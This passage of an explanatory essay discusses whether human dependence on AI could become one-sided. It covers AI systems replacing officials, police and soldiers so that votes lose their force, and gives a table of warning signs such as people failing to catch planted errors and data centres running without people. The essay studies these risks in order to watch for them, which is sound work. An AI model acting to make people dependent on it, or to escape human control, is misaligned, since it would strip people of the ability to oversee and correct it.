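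This reply is strong for people who own property and whose AI systems answer to them, but weaker for someone with no savings who uses a free assistant that a company controls. Good advice also doesn't remove competition. A factory owner may know that everyone would be better off if firms kept their human staff, and still go bankrupt if no other firm does. But AI might make agreements easier to negotiate and enforce, which would make more of these problems solvable than they are now.

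Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that people will stop being involved so quickly. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. Google's figure of 88% fits this forecast well, at least for now, though METR's conclusions about Anthropic fit it less well.

Institutions also serve some people they don't need. Rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, because pensioners vote and their families would be furious if the payments stopped. One answer, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that a vote counts only as long as officials, police officers and soldiers act on the result. If AI systems took over those jobs, pensioners would depend on the systems or on whoever directed them. It is therefore more important to watch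 who staffs the state than how many jobs there are in the economy.

### Signs of one-sided dependence

Dependence becomes one-sided if losing AI would harm people more each year while losing people would disrupt AI less. Both changes are necessary. People depend completely on farms without worrying that farms will take over, because farms also depend completely on people.

| What to measure | Warning sign |
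|---|---|
| How well people work when AI is withdrawn | They do worse than before they had it, and retraining takes longer each year |
| How many planted errors people find in AI's work | They find few, or their corrections make the results worse |
| Hours of human work behind each new AI model | The hours fall towards zero, including the hours spent choosing goals and tests |
| How long data centres could run without people | They could replace their own parts and secure their own power |
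| Who pays for governments and who staffs them | Wages supply little of the tax, and AI fills posts that can refuse orders |

The second and fourth rows correspond to Lo and Zhao's two thresholds, one for how accurately people judge AI and one for how well AI restores itself. A society could do badly on every row without people and AI becoming one individual, because total dependence on a few companies' systems would still fall under Rainey's first route.

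Measuring how much people depend on AI takes little effort. A hospital could do one session a month without AI and publish the detection rate. A single day would not reveal the full extent of the dependence, because people can cope with most things for a day, but a decline over many months would be easy to notice.

AI's dependence on people is harder to measure, because a few companies hold the data. Counting the hours people work would be far more useful than measuring the share of code that AI writes, which can reach 100% while people still make all the important decisions. Naam wants companies to compete over how much of this data they publish, and credits OpenAI with setting the standard and Google with starting to follow it. Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest, said it redacted information to avoid helping other developers go faster.
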